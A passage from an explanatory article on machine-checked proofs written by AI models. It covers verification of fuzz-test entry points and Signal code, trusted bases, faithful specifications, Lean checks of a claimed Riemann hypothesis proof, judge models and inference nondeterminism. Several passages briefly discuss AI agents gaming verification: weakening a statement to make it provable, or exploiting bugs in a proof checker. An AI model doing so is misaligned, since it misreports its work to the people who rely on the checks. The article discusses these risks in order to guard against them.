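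The programmer can complete the proof by changing the function to return a larger type of number, or by leaving the function alone and proving a weaker statement that applies only if x is greater than −2,147,483,648. The second proof is valid, but every program that calls the function must then never pass in the excluded number.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a wrong attempt does little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. People therefore don't need to trust the model or read its proof, provided they trust the checker and have read the statement being proved.

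### From fuzz tests to proofs

Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously fuzzes widely used open-source libraries, such as those that programs use to read images or compressed files. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to some part of the library. The test fails if the program crashes.

In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's researchers and Theorem, a formal-verification company, describe how they turned such tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. For each, the specification amounts to this:

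for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally

This rules out crashes, failed assertions (checks the programmer wrote into the code to stop it if something is wrong) and memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. This can happen, for example, when a file is labelled as containing 10 bytes but actually contains 500. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes memory-safety errors as the largest class of exploited vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs.

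Because the libraries already had fuzz tests, the researchers didn't have to invent a separate specification for each one. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker in Rocq, a system for formal proofs, checked them against the specifications. The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that a processor executes, in this case a RISC-V processor. A proof about the original C code would also depend on the compiler translating it correctly.

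The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A person reading one line per second without breaks would need almost six years to read them. OpenNET, a Russian news site for open-source software, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

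As with the Java function, a proof can't succeed if the program has a bug that violates the specification. OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Some of the proofs cover the repaired code, so anyone still using the old version of such a library doesn't have the guarantee.

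Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the targets Claude could not prove, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes. It has invited others to check the work.

### What "cannot crash" leaves out

A library that never crashes can still give wrong results. For example, a program that reported every XML file as empty would meet the specification above, as long as it exited normally. Proving that the results are right requires a more detailed specification. In one case described by OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard.

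Each guarantee also covers only one entry point, so a function that the fuzz test never calls could still have bugs. The guarantee holds only under stated conditions, which EconoTimes lists as a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of how Linux and the RISC-V processor behave.

Most users also run a different version of the compiled code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual support library on Linux. The RISC-V programs used musl, a simpler alternative. Many memory errors in the C code would appear in every compiled version, so the proofs are good evidence about the library in general, but they cover only the version that Claude analysed.

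Leip illustrates the difference with `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. In musl for RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The glibc version used on his team's x86 computer has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, because it uses special instructions to work faster. His team, from the security companies Zellic and V12, nevertheless proved a security property of a complete x86 program with glibc. They started in mid-September 2026 and published the result on 30 October.

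### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The messaging app Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Researchers had previously studied the security of its protocol, which two phones use to agree on keys and change them during a conversation. But a programming error can make the code insecure even if the protocol is secure, so Google DeepMind tried to prove security properties of the code itself.

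In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe a system of several AI agents. One agent writes specifications in Lean with human guidance. Once people have approved a specification, other agents search for proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirms that it establishes the approved statement, so an agent can't make its task easier by changing the statement.

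The properties go far beyond the absence of crashes. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation can become secure again after a theft, once the two phones exchange new keys. The proofs also cover authentication (each phone is really talking to the intended partner) and the secrecy of the first key exchange.

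The proofs are about compiled code for 64-bit ARM processors, the type in most phones. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider them the first to connect guarantees about a protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. (The summary of the company's announcement, by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, mentions "over three million lines", so such counts are best read as rough indications.)

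DeepMind also tested the method by putting two previously repaired bugs back into a separate copy of the code, according to *AlphaProof Code*, a German news report (Schock, 2026). In both cases, the system produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, because an agent may fail when a proof is difficult. If the system had proved the altered code secure, the specification would have been too weak. But two bugs are a small sample, and the developers knew about both in advance.

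According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the researchers analysed a small test program that uses Signal's library for conversations between two people, so the proofs don't cover the whole library or the whole app. They also wouldn't help a user whose phone an attacker already controls.

### Time and labour

For a long time, the standard example of verified software was seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for every line of code. Few companies could justify that much work for an ordinary program.

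In the project on liblzma, a compression library, AI agents wrote and repaired the proofs, while people controlled the function contracts, which state what each function may assume and what it must guarantee. The agents completed 22 proofs, each about the body of one function. They took 1,595 agent sessions, or about 72 per proof.

| Project | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof | Time or labour |
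|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Complete specified behaviour of a microkernel | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| liblzma | Memory safety of 22 functions | – | 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days |
| Anthropic and Theorem | No crashes from 239 entry points | 180 million | A few weeks |
| AlphaProof Code | Security properties of Signal conversations | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

The speed-up is real, but smaller than it looks in the table. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, which is far harder than proving that a program doesn't crash. Calendar time also leaves out how many agents worked in parallel, so four weeks of work could have required a very large computing bill. And the newer projects started with proof systems and processor models that other people had spent years developing.

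Line counts don't measure quality either. AI-written proofs may be much longer than necessary, and a computer has to check every line. The liblzma researchers had a group of agents rewrite finished proofs to shorten the checking time.

### The trusted base of a software proof

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict to be valid. For a proof about compiled code, it includes the specification, a model of the processor, assumptions about the operating system, and the proof checker.

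The processor model describes what each instruction does to the computer's memory and registers, which are small storage cells inside the processor. If the model misdescribes an instruction, a proof that relies on it may not hold for the real processor. For RISC-V, an official task group maintains a model in a language called Sail. In its notes on a machine-checked result about the RISC-V system SP1, the Ethereum Foundation says readers must also trust the programs that convert the Sail model and SP1's own rules into Lean. An error in either conversion could make the proof apply to a slightly different system.

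Programs rely on the operating system for memory, files and other resources, so its behavior matters. Leip assumes that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, that nothing outside the program interferes with it, and that the processor is the exact type in his team's test computer. The proven statement also holds if the program crashes while glibc is starting up, before the main part of the program begins. These conditions are reasonable for a first result, but a reader who saw only "end to end" would probably not guess them.

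Analysing compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this a real advantage because compilers have many bugs, but points out that the analysis still relies on models of the processor and of Linux, which need checking themselves. The liblzma proofs are about the C code, so anyone who relies on them for a running program also has to trust the compiler.

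The proof checker is a comparatively small part of the trusted base, and thousands of projects can share it. But an AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept could, in principle, exploit a bug in it. Keles notes that people now discuss this possibility when a new Lean proof appears, and that a separate program called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs.

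Software outside the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that runs programs written in Lean. The proof about zlib didn't cover the runtime, so the bug doesn't contradict the proof, but it could still crash a user's program.

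Fuzzing is still useful after a proof. *Keel* (2026) describes a small proof checker designed to run inside the Linux kernel, where it checks the certificate accompanying a program before the program may run. Its developers proved that Keel accepts only valid steps, then fuzzed Keel and an older, unproved checker with about 64 million deliberately altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or misused memory. In the older checker, fuzzing found five of the bugs on the developers' numbered list, including two that no other method had found.

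The proof about Keel assumes that the compiler and the computer's memory behave as the model describes. The fuzzing experiment couldn't strengthen the proof, but it tested those assumptions on a real machine. The proof also made the fuzzing more informative, because it left only two explanations when the older checker accepted a step that Keel rejected. Either the older checker had a bug, or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification. The developers read each case to find out which.

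### Does the difficulty move to the specification?

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that proofs have become easy to produce, and that the hard parts of verification are now describing the program accurately and stating what it should do. A head of engineering at Anthropic had reported that Claude found 16 sets of fixes by translating a software kit into formal logic, and some readers concluded that anyone could now verify a program with a short prompt. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but disagree with that conclusion.

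The first problem arises when a language model writes its own description of a program in logic. If the model leaves out a branch that handles errors, a proof about the description is weak evidence about the program. Researchers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude produced more or less the textbook version of the underlying method, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

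One remedy is to prove that the description and the code match. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers working on the Monad blockchain first proved properties of a model of its balance checks, and in doing so found a design bug before anyone had written the code. Later they proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model, so the earlier results applied to it too. Proofs about compiled code mostly avoid the risk of a mismatch, because they start from the program's own instructions and use one processor model for every program.

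If no such proof exists, Tolmach and Klaus suggest a check that takes less work. A developer can run the description and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This can't prove that they are equivalent, but it finds some translation errors.

The other problem, a specification that doesn't express what people want, can affect any proof. For the Java function above, "the result is never negative" is a poor specification, because a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. A better one adds that the result must equal x or −x.

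Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model translated into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The translation treated x as a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Every specially trained translation model in that study made silent changes of this kind.

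They cite other results that support the same conclusion. Lean could process 89.5% of the graduate-level mathematical statements that one agent wrote, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Language models that wrote specifications for Verus, a tool for checking Rust programs, sometimes left out assumptions about the input or allowed wrong outputs. Judge models missed a quarter of these faulty specifications, so an operator can't solve the problem just by adding a judge.

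The usual reply is that a specification is much shorter than the proof, so people can concentrate on reading the specification carefully. Leip makes this argument, and adds that the processor model and the proof checker need review only once, while the statements about each program are small. For AlphaProof Code, a specialist working at 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours to review the 26,000 trusted lines, and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to review the 6.5 million lines of proof.

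That comparison overstates how much work the specification saves, though, because without a proof a reviewer would read the program. The actual saving depends on the property. "Exits normally on every input below 64 MB" fits in one line and applies to hundreds of programs, so reviewing it is far easier than looking for memory errors in all of them. A complete description of what a program should do may take as long to understand as the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus point out that seL4 needed years of expert work on its specification.

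Short specifications can also be hard to judge. The faulty statement about 3ˣ is a single line, but a reader who doesn't notice that x is a natural number will miss the error.

For some software, nobody can write a satisfactory specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because no formula defines a good seat. Even for a database, he wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling the whole program "formally verified". He also sees an advantage in tests, because a failing test produces a bug report that anyone can inspect and reproduce. A proof covering all possible inputs makes a much stronger claim, but one error in the trusted base can invalidate it.

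Developers can look for weak specifications by planting errors in the code, as DeepMind did with Signal's old bugs. For the shop's function, they could change `days <= 30` to `days < 30` and try the proof again. If the specification only forbids returns after day 30, the proof will still succeed. The developers will then know to add a requirement that the shop accept returns up to and including day 30.

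## Checking mathematical proofs by machine

The specification for a mathematical proof is the statement of the theorem, which may be a single line that experts have known for a century. Checking the proof can then be almost entirely mechanical. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day, sooner than anyone could have read it.

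### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a theorem of the form "if A, then B" as a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. This toy theorem uses two such functions:

```
theorem toy (n : ℕ)
    (a : 4 ∣ n → 2 ∣ n)
    (b : 2 ∣ n → 2 ∣ n * n)
    (h : 4 ∣ n) :
    2 ∣ n * n :=
  b (a h)
```

The formula `4 ∣ n` means that 4 divides n without a remainder. Here `a` and `b` stand for two known facts, and `h` is the assumption that 4 divides n. The statement to prove is `2 ∣ n * n`, and the last line is the proof. The checker works through it from the inside out:

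1. In `a h`, the function `a` needs a proof that 4 divides n. `h` is one, so the result is a proof that 2 divides n.
2. In `b (a h)`, the function `b` needs a proof that 2 divides n. Step 1 has just produced one, so the result is a proof that 2 divides n × n.

The result matches the statement, so the checker accepts the proof. If the author had written `b h`, the checker would have rejected the proof, even though the theorem is true, because `b` needs a proof about 2 and `h` is about 4.

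A real proof has millions of such steps, and the checker applies the same small set of rules to each. Authors usually write in a more convenient style and let other parts of Lean fill in the details. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof must then pass the kernel, the small component that does the checking. The kernel therefore rejects the proof if the author, the AI or the software that fills in the details makes a mistake.

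Nobody therefore has to read the 17 million lines, just as nobody has to read proofs about software. One practical limit is that checking a very complicated proof can use vast amounts of memory (Langley 2026, *We have proof automation now*).

Writing a proof in a form that a machine can check used to take a lot of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about stacking spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

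### Does the statement mean what mathematicians mean?

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published eight days before Alpöge's release, lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: is the formal statement right, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through the same four points.

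Only people can settle whether the statement is right. On Xena, Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about whole numbers greater than zero:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because ℕ includes 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove the statement, so someone would soon notice this mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof.

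The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which people review carefully. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it in two lines of Lean. In words, if the Riemann zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Mathematicians already knew about the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis concerns the others. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

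A specialist can check the two lines in a few minutes, but also has to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`, which was in place well before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the formal theory of the zeta function and the statement of the hypothesis sixteen months before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have designed either to suit his proof.

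### Is that the statement the code proves?

A file of 17 million lines could contain a definition that has the same name as Mathlib's but makes the theorem easier to prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore wrote the theorem's statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement matches the theorem in Alpöge's code. Sutherland also checked that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, which rules out a hidden change to the definition of the zeta function.

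Such comparisons are necessary because Lean code published alongside a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard writes on the Xena blog that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

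### Has anyone added an assumption?

Anyone can make a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis compile by adding one line:

`axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis`

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The kernel would accept a proof that used this axiom, because each step would follow from what came before. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a reader doesn't have to search the code for them.

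Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, both obtained this list for the five main theorems in the code. These include the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. The list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets Lean treat related objects as equal when it groups them into classes. Mathematicians ordinarily use all three ideas freely.

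An extra axiom may legitimately stand for an earlier published theorem that would take too long to formalize. But in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025), Jason Rute says he thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

### Could the checker itself be wrong?

The Lean kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In the summer of 2026, somebody found one that let it accept a proof of a false statement. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, but the proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker. Agreement between two checkers is therefore good evidence that a proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee it.

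Breitner reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, but he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit one unless someone explicitly asked it to.

He responded by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Every theorem it accepts holds in a mathematical model built from ordinary set theory, so it can't accept a false one unless set theory itself is inconsistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that the compiler and supporting software that run con-leche could still have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into a different programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's compiler too.

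Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, and Claude also found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone uneasy about that connection can rely on the official kernel and nanoda, which are older and also accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contains only data. Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, so malicious code in it could in principle interfere with the check. The exported file is 61.6 GB, and Sutherland has published it so others can check it without compiling anything.

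| Checker | What it checked | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Original Riemann proof | 80 threads | 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Original Riemann proof | 64 threads, about 50 GB of memory | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-leche | The whole of Mathlib, 2.5 million lines | 8 threads | About 100 seconds |

A thread is one of the streams of work a computer runs in parallel. A laptop may have 8 to 16, so checking the Riemann proof this quickly takes a large server. Lean's own kernel uses only one thread and takes much longer. Compiling the source can be even harder. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

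Some checkers returned no verdict at first. The version of con-leche that came with Lean didn't support one construction in the proof and so didn't check it, but a newer version accepted it. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its step limit on 5 of the 175,187 files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. A summary that listed only "passed" and "failed" would have misrepresented these undecided cases.

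Rubinstein ran his own checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the official kernel accepted each of them, and nanoda found no errors in the 1.48 million definitions and theorems on which the five results depend. He published the scripts and a dated log so that others can repeat the checks.

### The 76,000-line version

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. All 794 files compiled, the proof used the same three axioms, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

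That run took far longer than con-leche needed for the original, although its proof is much shorter. The run included Lean's slow single-threaded kernel, and the checkers probably also had to check the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses. A proof's line count is therefore a poor guide to checking time.

Neither version gives mathematicians an explanation they can easily follow. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of AI models, but its draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. He and others know that the theorem is true and can use it, but they may take years to understand why it is true.

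### Why the Yang–Mills proof needed a committee

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because its statement is short and uses definitions already in Mathlib. The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory is harder to state. Yang and Mills wrote down the underlying type of theory in 1954, according to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physicist's account of the problem. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that its quantum version is mathematically well defined. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof that it is.

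Such a theorem has roughly the form "there is an object with the following properties", and someone has to decide which properties make an object a quantum Yang–Mills theory. If they list too few, a simpler object may have all of them, and the proof will be valid but uninteresting.

A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined OpenAI's material. Their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test was a little too weak to show that the object was a Yang–Mills theory, so they formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed.

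This took weeks, and on 3 November Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean proof with the informal version. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written proof is 1,147 pages long. The committee caused controversy by withholding the material during the review, and released the rest on 25 November without endorsing it.

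The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. No proof checker could have found this, because a Lean proof has to contain or import every result it uses but doesn't have to record who first thought of each one.

Other formal statements take even more reading to judge. On Xena, Buzzard describes a statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of symmetry) depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions.

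He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that those definitions are right. A classification with a wrong entry would probably be false, and then no proof could exist. This reasoning works less well for an existence theorem like Yang–Mills, where a mistake in the definitions can make the statement easier to prove.

In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry for Lean proofs, meant to spare each reader this work. He lists three things to establish about an entry: that the proof passes the checker, that it adds no axioms or other cheats, and that the formal statement matches the description in words.

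### Judge models that grade written proofs

More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code. Three of these have since been retracted because of a sign error, which a proof checker would have caught. A judge model can read a written proof without anyone formalizing it first, but it can miss a false step or a gap.

Early results were poor. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade AI solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the same solutions. The models inflated the scores by up to a factor of 20, awarding points for steps that were wrong or merely asserted. Accepting a flawed proof is the typical failure, because a fluent proof with a gap looks much like a complete one.

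Better models soon narrowed the difference. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains over 5,000 AI-written proofs that people have marked correct or incorrect. Its best AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right verdict on about 85% of the test proofs, compared with about 90% for a person. If half of all proofs were wrong and the judge's two error rates were both 15%, then 15% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. That might be acceptable for marking homework, but not for checking a result that a mathematician wants to build on.

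Graders do better with more guidance. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave a Gemini model a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones, where 1 would be perfect. A high correlation means the grader ranks work much as people do, but it doesn't rule out a constant error like the one judges made on the learners' essays. Open research problems also have no reference solution to give the grader.

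Models can be more useful for finding errors in a proof than for certifying that there are none. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. If a model flags a step on page 300, a specialist can read that page and decide whether the objection is right. If the model finds no errors, someone would have to read all 940 pages to confirm that there are none.

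### Judge models that compare statements

A judge model can also compare a formal statement with the original problem, which a proof checker can't do. *TheoremForge* (January 2026), a system that turns written problems into formal ones, has seven models vote on whether the two match. The proof checker then checks the proof, so the models only have to compare two short texts.

If each of the seven models independently missed a quarter of the wrong statements, as judges did with the Rust specifications, a majority vote would miss only about 7%. But models often make the same errors, and all seven might read ℕ as the numbers from 1 upwards and approve Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

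## Repeating and auditing a check

The result may change if TheoremForge's seven models vote on the same statement again, whereas Lean's kernel will accept the same stored proof every time. That difference matters when a customer, a court or a regulator questions a verdict months later, because someone then has to repeat the check or work out from the records what happened.

### Rounding and batches

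A language model scores every possible next token. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring one, so the same prompt should produce the same text. But each score is the result of many additions, and the hardware rounds the intermediate results, so the order of the additions can affect the total.

Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and a judge's score for "yes" is 10 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04. Adding from left to right gives 10.0, because 10.04 rounds down to 10.0 each time. Adding the four small numbers first gives 0.16, and 10.16 rounds to 10.2. If "no" scores 10.1, the order of addition decides the verdict. In a real model, these rounding differences are usually tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores.

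In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation in a model's answers to the same request mainly to batching. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. An identical batch gives an identical result, but users can't control who else is using the server, so the same request can produce different answers at busy and quiet times. Many engineers had blamed the parallel parts of a GPU, which may finish in a different order each time.

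The lab gave an open model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to a version of the software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a test with a smaller model.

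When a judge reasons before answering, a near tie between tokens can change the outcome at thousands of places, instead of the single place in a one-word reply. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen differently, two runs of 5,000 tokens would diverge about 39% of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is worst in reasoning models, and that changing the number or type of GPUs can also alter the responses.

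Differently worded outputs often have the same conclusion. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change in server load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

### What the repair costs now

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running open models, have both adopted the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the fix mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so answers can repeat even above temperature zero. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its version is still in beta and users have to switch it on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for both training and running its models.

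The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch through the slower software and cut the server's output by 56%. Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over four GPUs and found that the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM took between about 1.6 and 10 times as long per token as the normal modes. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it keeps the fast software and fixes only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. An operator who runs a judge in-house may therefore soon get repeatable verdicts with little slowdown, as long as the hardware, software and settings stay the same.

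Customers of a hosted model have less control. In *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI promised only that outputs would "mostly be identical" with the same seed and settings. Responses also carried a system fingerprint, a code that changed whenever the company altered its configuration. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the version of its programming interface released on 21 October 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. The company suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead, but that can't make the model's verdicts repeatable.

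### A changed model or a reworded prompt

A judge may give a different verdict on the same output for reasons other than batching. The provider may have changed the model or the way it runs, or the operator may have reworded the prompt. To distinguish batching effects from provider changes, an operator can run a fixed set of labelled outputs five times in one day and see how much the verdicts vary through rounding and random choices. If results a month later fall well outside that range, the provider has probably changed something, as may have happened with the Claude models that checked references in May and September.

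When the operator changes a language-model judge's prompt, old and new verdicts may differ because they are based on slightly different criteria, even if the model is the same. The operator should therefore give each prompt a version number and store that number with every verdict.

Eventually, the provider may withdraw the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's own service no longer offers Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Opus 4.1, which misjudged the park-admission example. Anthropic also retired Sonnet 4.5, the judge in the main comparison with ARc, on 30 November 2026. Other companies that offer Claude models set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, but for now an outsider may be unable to repeat those verdicts.

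### When an exact method gives a different result

A rule returns the same verdict only if its inputs are the same. The reference checker could flag a real paper in May and confirm it in September because Crossref had added the record in between. The shop's 30-day rule also depends on the date. If someone reruns it two months after the assistant correctly accepted a return on day 20, it will calculate 80 days and reject the same return. The shop can avoid this by storing the value the rule used, "20 days", instead of recalculating it.

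An SMT solver can also give different results for equivalent inputs. It uses heuristics to choose where to search first, so renaming a variable or reordering the rules can make the search take much longer, even though the question is the same. If the search then exceeds the time limit, the solver returns "unknown" for a question it answered before.

A solver may succeed on a question and then fail after a harmless edit to it. Specialists in program verification call this proof instability, and they measure it by making many such edits and counting how often the solver still succeeds. In a large project, a programmer may edit one function and find that the proof about another now fails.

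A timeout on a repeat run lowers coverage, but it isn't evidence that the earlier verdict was wrong. It would be far more serious if the solver returned "possible" and then "impossible" for the same question, because one of those answers would have to be false.

Operators can avoid some of this variation. A time limit in seconds makes the verdict depend on how busy the computer is, so some solvers, including Z3, also accept a limit on the amount of work. With the same version of the solver, a work limit should give the same result on a busy machine as on an idle one. Having the solver write out a proof, if it can, is better still, because a proof checker can then follow the recorded steps without repeating the search.

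Proof checkers can also reach limits, as lean4lean did with the Riemann proof. A record should therefore include the limits that applied as well as the verdict.

### The record each method leaves

The table lists what an operator would have to keep for a later review.

| Checker | What to keep | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
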